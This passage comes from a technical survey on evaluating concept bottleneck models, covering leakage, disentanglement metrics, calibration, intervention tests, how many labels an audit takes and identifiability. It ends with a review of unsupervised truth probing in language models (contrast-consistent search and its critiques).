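Part of the drop could come from the pictures being synthetic. To reduce that risk, Bader and colleagues kept only species that an ordinary CUB classifier always recognised in unaltered synthetic pictures, but that classifier was not one of the networks they tested. The CBM results also cover only the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112. Someone with a different task would have to build a similar test set.

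### Leakage

A concept's output can match its labels perfectly and still carry extra information. Suppose the "crest" output is 0.95 for every cardinal, 0.85 for every waxwing and below 0.2 for birds without crests. Every value is correct when rounded to yes or no, and the AUC is 1. But a predictor can tell cardinals from waxwings by this number alone, although both have crests. An explanation that attributes the answer "cardinal" to the crest would be wrong.

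*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* shows this on knee x-rays with bottlenecks of a single concept. Predicting arthritis severity from the radiologists' value for one concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models that predicted severity through only one predicted concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Each predicted concept therefore contained much more information about severity than the radiologists' value for the same concept.

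Joint training encourages such behaviour, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found leakage without it too. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with every 4 and 5 removed. The correct answer for both concepts is therefore always "no", which doesn't help with the task, and guessing is right 50% of the time. The researchers trained the extractor on the concepts alone, then trained a predictor on the extractor's outputs. The predictor was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like one, so it differs between a 9 and a 2, and the predictor can use such differences to help tell odd from even.

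Missing concepts make leakage worse. In a second experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had outputs for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and give no information about it otherwise, so a predictor given only their true values reaches an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two outputs predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

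Rounding the outputs to yes or no before they reach the predictor removes the fractions. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this lowers accuracy to about 50% on data whose concepts are uninformative by design. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that rounded concepts cannot leak by definition, though this depends on how leakage is defined. Rounding prevents a single output from carrying extra detail, but the pattern of answers across a long list of outputs can still carry it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a good deal about the images, and in CUB the full row of 112 yes-or-no labels identifies the species.

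To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the predicted values, and subtract the F1 scores:

$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

They repeat this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, count negative gaps as zero, and scale the average so that its maximum is 1:

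$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

Suppose the true values of three concepts give F1 scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the predicted values give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.05, $Z$ is 0.5, and LEAK is 0.6 / (3 × 0.5) = 0.4. A LEAK of zero means the predicted concepts never did better than the true ones.

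The measure mostly worked as it should on simulated concepts. True concepts with added noise scored 0.001, and concepts that all had the task label mixed in scored between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on how much noise covered the label. But concepts blended with one another scored about 0.6 whether the blend made up a quarter of each value or all of it, so LEAK detects blending but doesn't measure how much there is. Bad models can also score well, because concepts too poor to predict the task at all show no gap. A low LEAK is therefore a good sign only when concept accuracy is high.

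*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses information theory instead. With $c$ for the yes-or-no concepts and $\hat c$ for the predicted probabilities, it defines leakage as

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $y$. In the example of the crests, $c$ is the same for cardinals and waxwings, and $\hat c$ removes the uncertainty between them.

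Some researchers defend leakage when the concept vocabulary is incomplete, since the model may need the extra information to be accurate. Even then, a user who reads the named concepts as the reasons for an answer is misled about why the model gave that answer.

### Disentanglement and impurity

Concepts can also carry information about one another. The most common measure of this, *DCI disentanglement*, starts by training a model such as a random forest to predict every true concept from all the learned ones. Let $R_{ij}$ be how much the forest relies on output $i$ to predict true concept $j$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the same number divided by the total for output $i$. The score of output $i$ is

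$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

$D_i$ is 1 if the output helps to predict a single concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score averages the $D_i$, giving more weight to outputs that the forest relies on more. *DCI-ES* (2022) explains that the full framework adds *completeness*, which is high when each concept is captured by a single output, and *informativeness*, which measures how well the outputs predict the concepts.

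Suppose the bird model has three concepts, and the importance of its "crest" output is 80% for crests and 10% for each of the other two. This output scores 0.42. An output split evenly between crests and black faces scores 0.37, only slightly less, although it is far more confusing to a reader. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticises the formula for giving low scores to outputs that reflect one concept well and the rest equally poorly.

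DCI has two other flaws. Its formula doesn't include the outputs' names, so an extractor whose "crest" output tracks black faces and whose "black face" output tracks crests still scores a perfect 1. DCI also gives a good extractor a lower score when the true concepts are correlated in the data, as many are in CUB, because each output then predicts other concepts as well as its own.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, designed the *oracle impurity score* (OIS) for correlated concepts. They compute a table $\pi(\hat c, c)$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the AUC for predicting true concept $j$ from output $i$. A second table, $\pi(c, c)$, uses the true concepts in place of the outputs. The score measures how far apart the tables are:

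$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi(\hat c, c)_{ij} - \pi(c, c)_{ij}\big)^2}$$

For "crest" and "black face", the two tables might look like this:

| | predicts crest | predicts black face |
|---|---|---|
| true crest | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "crest" output | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| true black face | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "black face" output | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The differences are 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the OIS is 0.25. An OIS of zero would mean that the outputs predict every concept exactly as well as the true labels do. Unlike DCI, the OIS rises when names are swapped, because each output then fails to predict its own concept. Debole and colleagues compute their OIS from the forest's importances instead of AUCs, so their values aren't comparable with those of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

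OIS examines one output at a time, so it misses information spread thinly over several. The companion *niche impurity score* measures how well a concept can be predicted from the outputs that don't correlate with it, averaged over concepts and correlation cut-offs. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which reports both scores, interprets 0.5 as no impurity and 1 as information dispersed across many outputs.

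Some of these measures overlap. Across 75 trained models, Debole and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between concept AUC and disentanglement, and of −0.76 between concept AUC and OIS. Leakage was unrelated to disentanglement and OIS, but it rose with task performance, with a correlation of 0.64. Someone who can run only two tests would therefore learn most from concept accuracy and leakage.

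### Calibration

Users who correct a model's least certain concepts rely on its probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) puts it for class labels, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.3 turn out to be true. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by their probability:

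$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert F_b - C_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin, $C_b$ their average probability and $F_b$ the share that are true. Suppose a model gives "crest" a probability of 0.9 on 100 photographs, 70 of which show a crest, and 0.1 on another 900, 90 of which do. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02, which looks excellent even though the model is overconfident when it reports a crest.

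The result also depends on where the bins begin and end. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues therefore use a variant without bins, which tracks the running total of the deviations and reports its full range. Neither version detects a useless concept. For example, a model that gives "crest" a probability of 0.1 for every photograph is perfectly calibrated if a tenth of the photographs show a crest.

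### Response to corrections

Experimenters test interventions by replacing predicted concepts with trusted values, a few at a time, and recording task accuracy after each step. An early rise in accuracy is a good sign, while flat accuracy suggests that the predictor hardly uses the concepts or that the predicted values were already right.

A falling curve means that entering correct concept values makes the predictor less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues explain how this can happen with the concept "curved beak". If the concept's output tracks the species, the predictor learns to use it as evidence about the species, but a person correcting it enters a value that describes the beak. Leakage has a similar effect. Entering 1 for the crest of both a cardinal and a waxwing is correct, but it removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 that the predictor relied on.

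A rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the corrected values don't come from the extractor. With enough corrections, the test measures how well the predictor works on true concepts. On CUB, the recorded values may also reveal the species.

### How many labels an audit takes

Apart from task accuracy, every test so far needs trusted concept labels. They can be far fewer than the labels for training. Suppose someone draws 100 photographs in which the model reports a crest, and finds that 80 really have one. With $n = 100$, $\hat p = 0.8$ and $z = 1.96$, the standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

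$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

which runs from about 71% to 87%. This is good enough to tell a usable concept from a bad one, but not to rank two decent ones. Halving the width takes about four times as many photographs.

Checking all 112 CUB concepts this way takes 11,200 judgements, about 2% of the 537,600 labels for the 4,800 training photographs that Debole and colleagues use. At the crowdworker's pace assumed for the full datasets, this would take one person a day. Of the 112 intervals, five or six will miss the true value by chance.

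These judgements measure only precision. Measuring recall requires photographs that have the concept, and nobody knows in advance which ones do. Finding 100 of them means checking about 1,000 random photographs if one in ten has the concept, or about 10,000 if one in a hundred does.

| Test, for 112 concepts | Photographs to label | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| precision | 100 per concept, chosen by the model | 11,200 |
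| recall, concepts present in 10% of photographs | 1,000, shared by all concepts | 112,000 |
| recall, concepts present in 1% | 10,000, shared by all concepts | 1,120,000 |
| DCI with 15,000 examples | 15,000, shared by all concepts | 1,680,000 |

For concepts as rare as one in a hundred, the audit needs twice as many labels as the training set, and the 4,800 training photographs would contain only about 48 examples of each. Checking a few of the photographs that the model marked "absent" leaves recall uncertain. Suppose the model marks a rare concept as present in 100 of 10,000 photographs, correctly in 80, and a person checks 100 of the other 9,900 without finding it. The concept could still be present in about 3% of those 9,900, which would mean nearly 300 missed cases and a recall of only 21%.

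The DCI row uses the sample size from *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which is 10,000 examples to train the concept predictors (boosted decision trees in that paper) and 5,000 to test them. This is practical for computer-drawn pictures, whose labels cost nothing. Smaller samples are possible, but LEAK, DCI and OIS all need every concept labelled on the same photographs, so the 100 photographs per concept collected for precision can't be used. Intervention tests that correct every concept also need all the concepts labelled on each photograph.

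### What can be tested without labels

Some checks need no concept labels for the task at hand. One, often applied to sparse autoencoders, is to retrain the model from a different random start and see whether it learns the same concepts. Concepts that change from run to run make poor explanations, but stable ones may still be wrong, since a concept named for a bird's beak can track the species instead in every run.

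Another test is to remove a concept by fixing its value at the average, then count how many answers change. This measures how much the predictor uses the concept's output, but not whether the output means what its name says. Tapli and colleagues recommend replacing the entire concept vocabulary with an irrelevant one and retraining. If task accuracy hardly changes, the accuracy achieved with the original concepts was not evidence for them.

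They also propose testing the vocabulary before any training. A vision-language model scores an image against all $K$ concepts, and a standard conversion turns the scores into shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to 1. The entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all fit about equally well. Low average entropy suggests that the vocabulary is relevant, but the concepts that stand out may be the wrong ones.

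When a concept comes from another labelled dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell that dataset's images from those of the new task. They estimate the distance between the two datasets as $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On their computer-drawn shapes, it correlated above 0.9 with the concepts' later errors. This makes it a useful warning before anyone relabels anything, provided that the concept's name means the same in both datasets.

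None of these checks would give a different result if someone exchanged the names "crest" and "black face".

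## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle about a concept

If the names of two concepts are swapped, anyone can correct them after looking at a few examples. Outputs that each mix several concepts are harder to repair, and unlabelled data may not reveal the mixing. A concept is *identifiable* if the data and the training objective allow only one solution, so that the learned concept must be the intended one. Theorists usually allow solutions to differ in the order of the outputs and in how each output codes its values, for example with 0 for "present", but they do not allow outputs to mix concepts.

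### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose a program draws birds from two numbers, crest height $z_1$ and wing darkness $z_2$. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A network receives only the pictures. Now define two other numbers:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection. The joint density of the original factors is

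$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

and it depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2 + u_2^2$. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normal with variance 1. A second program could draw $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, convert them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and run the first program. It would produce the same pictures equally often, so no number of pictures can reveal which program made them.

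An extractor that outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ loses no information, but its outputs make poor concepts. If someone names $u_1$ "crest height", a bird with an average crest and very dark wings ($z_1 = 0$, $z_2 = 2$) gets a value of 1.41, which wrongly indicates a tall crest. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so infinitely many such extractors exist.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem isn't peculiar to normal distributions, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved. They assume at least two factors that are independent and have a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although

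$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In words, every new factor changes whenever any old factor does. The proof reduces the general case to the rotation:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries.
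4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

If a method recovers $z$ perfectly, its outputs are completely mixed relative to $f(z)$, and the images are consistent with either $z$ or $f(z)$ having generated them. The theorem allows for success in practice, but only if the assumptions built into the method match the way the data arose. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors, which would be closer to real concepts.

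Their experiment tested whether the assumptions in existing methods were good enough. They used six variants of the *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstructs the image from them. Each variant adds a penalty meant to separate the factors. They trained each variant with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on seven collections of simple pictures, which produced 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which use the true factors.

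The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start, which often made a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a good one.

A user without labels therefore needs another way to recognise the runs that happen to disentangle well. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that can be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, and found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from picking at random. This fell to 54.9% when the disentanglement measure changed too.

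### Why task labels don't settle it

Task labels add information, but it often doesn't help separate concepts. A linear predictor can undo the rotation here, just as it could recover $a_1$ from the meaningless concepts $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$, so both extractors allow equally good predictions of the species.

One might hope that yes-or-no concepts and a known rule would remove this freedom. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, explain why they may not. They mention a self-driving car that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Suppose the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and that the extractor has swapped the two:

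| On the road | Right answer | Extractor reports | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | go | nothing | go |
| pedestrian | stop | red light | stop |
| red light | stop | pedestrian | stop |
| both | stop | both | stop |

A model that misreports some situations but still gets every answer right has the lowest possible task loss. It has learned a *reasoning shortcut*. Of the 256 ways to assign one of the four reports to each of the four situations, 27 always lead to the right answer, but only one of the 27 reports every situation correctly.

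The error matters when someone uses the concepts for another task. An ambulance may pass a red light but must stop for a pedestrian, and with the swapped version of the extractor it would fail to stop. Training on both tasks from the start would cut the 27 possibilities to four. All four detect pedestrians correctly, and they differ only in whether they detect a red light when there is also a pedestrian. But the ambulance's task labels are the same as pedestrian labels, so much of that gain comes from concept supervision.

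An ordinary CBM also has to learn the rule, so it can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts in a task where the model must say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With only a few different digits allowed, they found about 60 if the rule is fixed and about 110,000 if the model learns it. Most of the 110,000 differ only in how the rule treats concept values that the extractor never outputs. Ignoring those differences leaves about 127, which is still about twice as many as with a fixed rule.

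### When shortcuts disappear

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove when a CBM trained on task labels alone must learn the right concepts. Let $\alpha$ be the map from true concepts to learned ones, $\beta$ the learned rule and $\beta^*$ the true rule. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
2. The true concepts determine the answer.
3. The predictor gains nothing by hedging. If two sets of concept values lead to different answers, a mixture of them never produces a more confident answer than the better of the two does alone.
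4. Every pair of deterministic maps that fits the training data, meaning that $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$ for every combination $g$ of true concepts in the data, is correct up to the order and coding of the concepts.

Any model that reaches the best possible task loss then has the right concepts and the right rule, again up to order and coding. Someone still has to work out which output represents which concept.

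Many common architectures meet the third condition. The first two often fail on photographs such as CUB's, where legs and tails may be hidden and the individual labels do not reliably determine the species. Checking the fourth requires knowing the true concepts, the true rule and which combinations appear in the training data. This is feasible for a designed task, but hardly feasible for CUB's 112 bird attributes.

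Adding two digits meets all four conditions if the same extractor reads each digit separately. When the rule is known to be addition, two pictures of a 7 must give 14, so the extractor has to read each one as a 7. Asking only whether the sum is odd removes this constraint, because an extractor that reads every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0 still gets the answer right.

The experiments followed the theory closely. None of the models below had concept labels. The third task, Clevr, uses computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. Before scoring, the researchers matched each learned concept to the true concept it correlated with best, so learning the concepts in a different order doesn't lower the scores.

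| Task | Rule | Task F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of two digits | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| is the sum odd? | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| is the sum odd? | given | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Clevr | learned | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Clevr | given | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Even the good result in the first row depended on a small loss term that encouraged the model to use all ten digit values. Without that term, the concept score fell to 0.74 while the task score stayed at 0.98.

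Three popular remedies use no concept labels: reconstructing the image from the concepts, spreading the outputs evenly over the concept values, and making the outputs stable when the image is cropped or blurred. None improved the concept score on the odd-sum task, alone or together, though the last stopped the model from merging different digits. Concept labels improved every measure.

However, concept labels don't guarantee that a model learns the right rule. In another test, the training pairs never had an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then succeed in training by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, but this rule fails on the missing pairs. Without extra supervision, the task F1 was 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.01 on the missing ones. Labels for every digit raised the score on the missing combinations to 0.40. Also training the rule on true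 concepts paired with their answers raised it to 0.97.

### What narrows the choice, and at what price

In the rotation example, the pictures leave only the angle and a possible reflection undetermined. Labelling crest height and wing darkness for a couple of birds would settle both. Real networks can mix factors in more complicated ways, but the example shows why the number of labels needn't grow with the number of pictures.

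Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested this on four of the same kinds of simple pictures. They trained groups of 36 autoencoders without labels, scored each autoencoder on 100 labelled examples, and kept the best. Two of the three measures, including DCI disentanglement, ranked the models in much the same order with 100 examples as with 10,000. So 100 examples can be enough to choose between models, even though an exact score takes thousands.

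Selection still worked with imperfect labels, both when Locatello and colleagues rounded each factor to at most five values and when they replaced 10% of the values at random. It worked somewhat less well when they labelled only two of the factors. They advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. Labelling 100 examples for ten concepts takes 1,000 judgements, or around 40 minutes at the crowdworker's pace used earlier.

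The same labels can also go into the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{unsupervised loss} + \gamma \times \text{cross-entropy on the labelled examples}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the labels. With 100 labelled examples, this beat using them only for selection in 70.5% of trials. Networks trained on the labelled examples alone did worse than either, so the unlabelled pictures were contributing something.

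This is the most practical of the options, but the evidence comes from images with a handful of factors, all known and most of them common. A rare CUB attribute might appear in only one of 100 photographs. Selection also works only if at least one of the 36 models is good. Spreading a few labels through the embedding space of an existing network avoids training that many models.

**Pairs of examples.** If two drawings have the same crest height but different wing darkness, $z_1$ is the same for both and $z_2$ differs by $\delta$. Both rotated outputs change, by $0.71\delta$ and $-0.71\delta$. Requiring only one output to change within such a pair during training therefore rules out every rotation except those that reorder the factors or reverse their signs.

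Training on pairs of images does not require measuring an attribute, such as a crest, but someone has to know that it is equal in both images. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) uses image pairs labelled with which attribute changed, but not by how much. It finds that the method can still fail when the learned representation has too many dimensions, because one part of the representation can be enough to reconstruct the image, leaving the other parts unused. It concludes that there is no general guarantee of separating all the factors.

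Pairs are easy to collect when a camera or a simulator produces them. Two frames of a video show the same bird, so its species and markings stay fixed while its pose changes. Such pairs can separate markings from pose, but they cannot separate crest from wing colour, because all the markings stay fixed together. Pairs that differ only in the crest hardly occur in nature.

**Sparsity.** Suppose instead that most birds have neither a crest nor dark wings, and a few have one or the other. A bird with only a crest has the values (1, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1. After the rotation, its values are (0.71, 0.71), which sum to about 1.41. Penalising this sum therefore favours the original factors. If the factors were normally distributed, the average sum would be the same at every angle, so the penalty wouldn't help.

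This argument holds only if the network mixes the factors linearly. Locatello and colleagues cite a classic result showing that independent factors that aren't normally distributed can be recovered from linear mixtures. No comparable result holds for nonlinear mixtures in general. Sparse autoencoders apply a sparsity penalty to a network's activations. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), a company's account of its own language model, similarly notes that activations can be split along infinitely many directions, so any method that splits them depends on strong assumptions.

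The assumption that each example has few concepts is often reasonable, but many concepts occur together. If every crested bird also has dark wings, those birds have the values (1, 1), which sum to 2. Rotation changes these values to (1.41, 0), which sum to 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for one output that represents "crest and dark wings" than for two separate concepts.

**Several environments.** Suppose a second set of drawings comes from a region where crest height varies more, with a variance of 4, while wing darkness still has a variance of 1. The original factors are uncorrelated in both regions. The rotated outputs are uncorrelated in the first region, but in the second their correlation is

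$$\frac{(4 - 1)/2}{(4 + 1)/2} = 0.6$$

Requiring uncorrelated outputs in both regions therefore rules out the rotation. If both variances had grown by the same factor, the second region would not have helped rule it out.

This approach needs no concept labels, but it does need a record of each example's environment, and the environments have to differ in the right way. Bortolotti and colleagues cite a 2024 result of this kind for concepts that a network encodes linearly. The hospital, season or country an example came from can serve as the record without extra labelling. But these environments rarely differ in just one concept, and a new hospital may also use a different x-ray machine, which changes how the same concept looks.

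### A test case in language models

Human labels for truth may be unavailable or wrong exactly where a model has information its users lack. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and this seemingly special property of truth could take the place of labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) on this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

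CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The two texts share everything except the answer, which makes this a version of learning from pairs. The method runs both through a language model and records the activations. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe is linear and outputs a probability $p$ that the text is true. Its loss for each pair has two parts:

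$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

CCS is trained to minimise the sum of a consistency loss and a confidence loss, averaged over pairs of texts. The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This includes the case where both are 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises the smaller probability for being far from 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. CCS then answers the question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which gives 0.85 for "yes" in the first case.

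Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, each with equal numbers of both answers, so guessing would score 50%. The averages below exclude one model whose training included most of the datasets. *Zero-shot* means taking the answer the language model gives the higher probability, and *calibrated* means shifting the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time.

| Method | Uses labels to train | Accuracy | Spread across prompts |
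|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot | no | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| zero-shot, calibrated | no | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| main direction of variation between the paired activations | no | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | no | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| logistic regression | yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS outperforms calibrated zero-shot answers by 4 points on average, but the difference ranges from a loss of 2.2 points for RoBERTa to a gain of 12.7 for T5. In one test, a misleading prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the UnifiedQA model's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

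The method in the third row finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, without using the logic of negation. It does almost as well as CCS, which suggests that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and rather little from its special loss.

CCS also needs some human input. The loss doesn't fix which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used labels to find the more accurate reading and reported that one. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle settle this, but a few labels would be simpler. If a probe is right 71% of the time, 25 labelled questions are enough to identify the correct reading with a probability of about 99%. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that someone has to construct data with clear positive and negative cases.

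### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and write $h = 1$ for yes and $h = 0$ for no. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Then

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

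The probe reaches the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is $h$.

Their second theorem shows that any probe, perfect or not, can be converted into one that matches a chosen property on every question. Wherever the probe's answer differs from that property, the conversion replaces each of its two probabilities, p, with 1 − p. This leaves the consistency loss unchanged, because the sum of the two probabilities stays the same distance from 1. The confidence loss is also unchanged if it is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

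These proofs allow any function as a probe, while CCS uses a linear one. Many properties may have no linear probe that detects them in this way, so the theorems leave open whether CCS finds truth in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

The first experiment used film reviews, where the question is whether a review is positive. A random half of the prompts contained the added word "Banana", and the other half contained "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for CCS and the other unsupervised methods. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The same word appears in both halves of a contrast pair, so a linear probe can do this only if the activations record how the word combines with the answer.

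Real data rarely contain such an odd signal. In a more natural version, each prompt included an opinion from a character called Alice, with the opinion again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The result may be less general than it looks, because the effect was as clear in a second language model only when Alice was much more insistent. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probes may simply have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

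A third version left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She was correct except on texts about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give. The other unsupervised methods, which have no theory of truth behind them, mostly stayed correct.

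Logistic regression trained on labels worked well throughout, so the right answers were present in the activations. The unsupervised methods had no basis for selecting them over a more prominent feature. The experiments also provide a test that requires no concept labels, which is to insert a random word and check whether the probe's outputs track it. A probe that fails is unreliable, but one that passes may still track a feature that wasn't tested.

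### Replies and later methods

Burns argued in a 2022 essay that only a few features in a language model would behave like truth, so a user could list them and pick the right one. A handful of labels might then be enough. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation. Adding more rules of logic would not exclude them. Neither side has counted these features, though the number of labels needed depends on how many there are. Each well-chosen question can at best halve the list, so a thousand candidates would take about ten questions if the probes made no errors. The harder part is finding questions on which the candidates disagree and a person knows the answer.

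Other replies try to make the distracting features less prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the final "Yes" or "No", but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It therefore groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form separate clusters, this removes the average difference between them. The method doesn't help distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character in the text.

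*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the trained probe with a problem that linear algebra can solve directly, so the result no longer depends on random starting values, which had led CCS probes to different results in the banana experiment. The paper also confirms earlier evidence that language models encode truth together with *polarity*, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. The direction that separates true from false can therefore differ between sentences like "cats are mammals" and "cats are not fish".

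*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) abandons the probe and searches for a set of answers that the language model finds coherent as a whole. It compares this method with the best CCS result over all layers and both readings of the scale:

| Benchmark | CCS | Coherence search |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
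| Alpaca (which response is better) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

These are large gains, but the method does no better than chance when the intended concept isn't salient to the model. It may thus work well for recovering concepts that a model already uses heavily, but poorly for teaching it a distinction that one group of users cares about.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) stress-tested CCS and newer methods, and all of them lost accuracy when the data contained a highly salient feature other than truth. Users can't rely on unlabelled questions to detect this, because a probe that follows the wrong feature may be just as consistent and confident as one that follows truth. They would detect it by comparing the probe's answers with trusted answers to a few questions on which that feature and the truth differ.

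## Letting vision-language and language models write the labels

Captioned images, unlike unlabelled ones, link words to what a picture shows. Machine-labelled CBMs use that link in place of annotators, either by training on a vision-language model's labels or by feeding its scores directly into the predictor. Their concepts therefore have names from the start, but whether the names fit depends on the vision-language model's accuracy.

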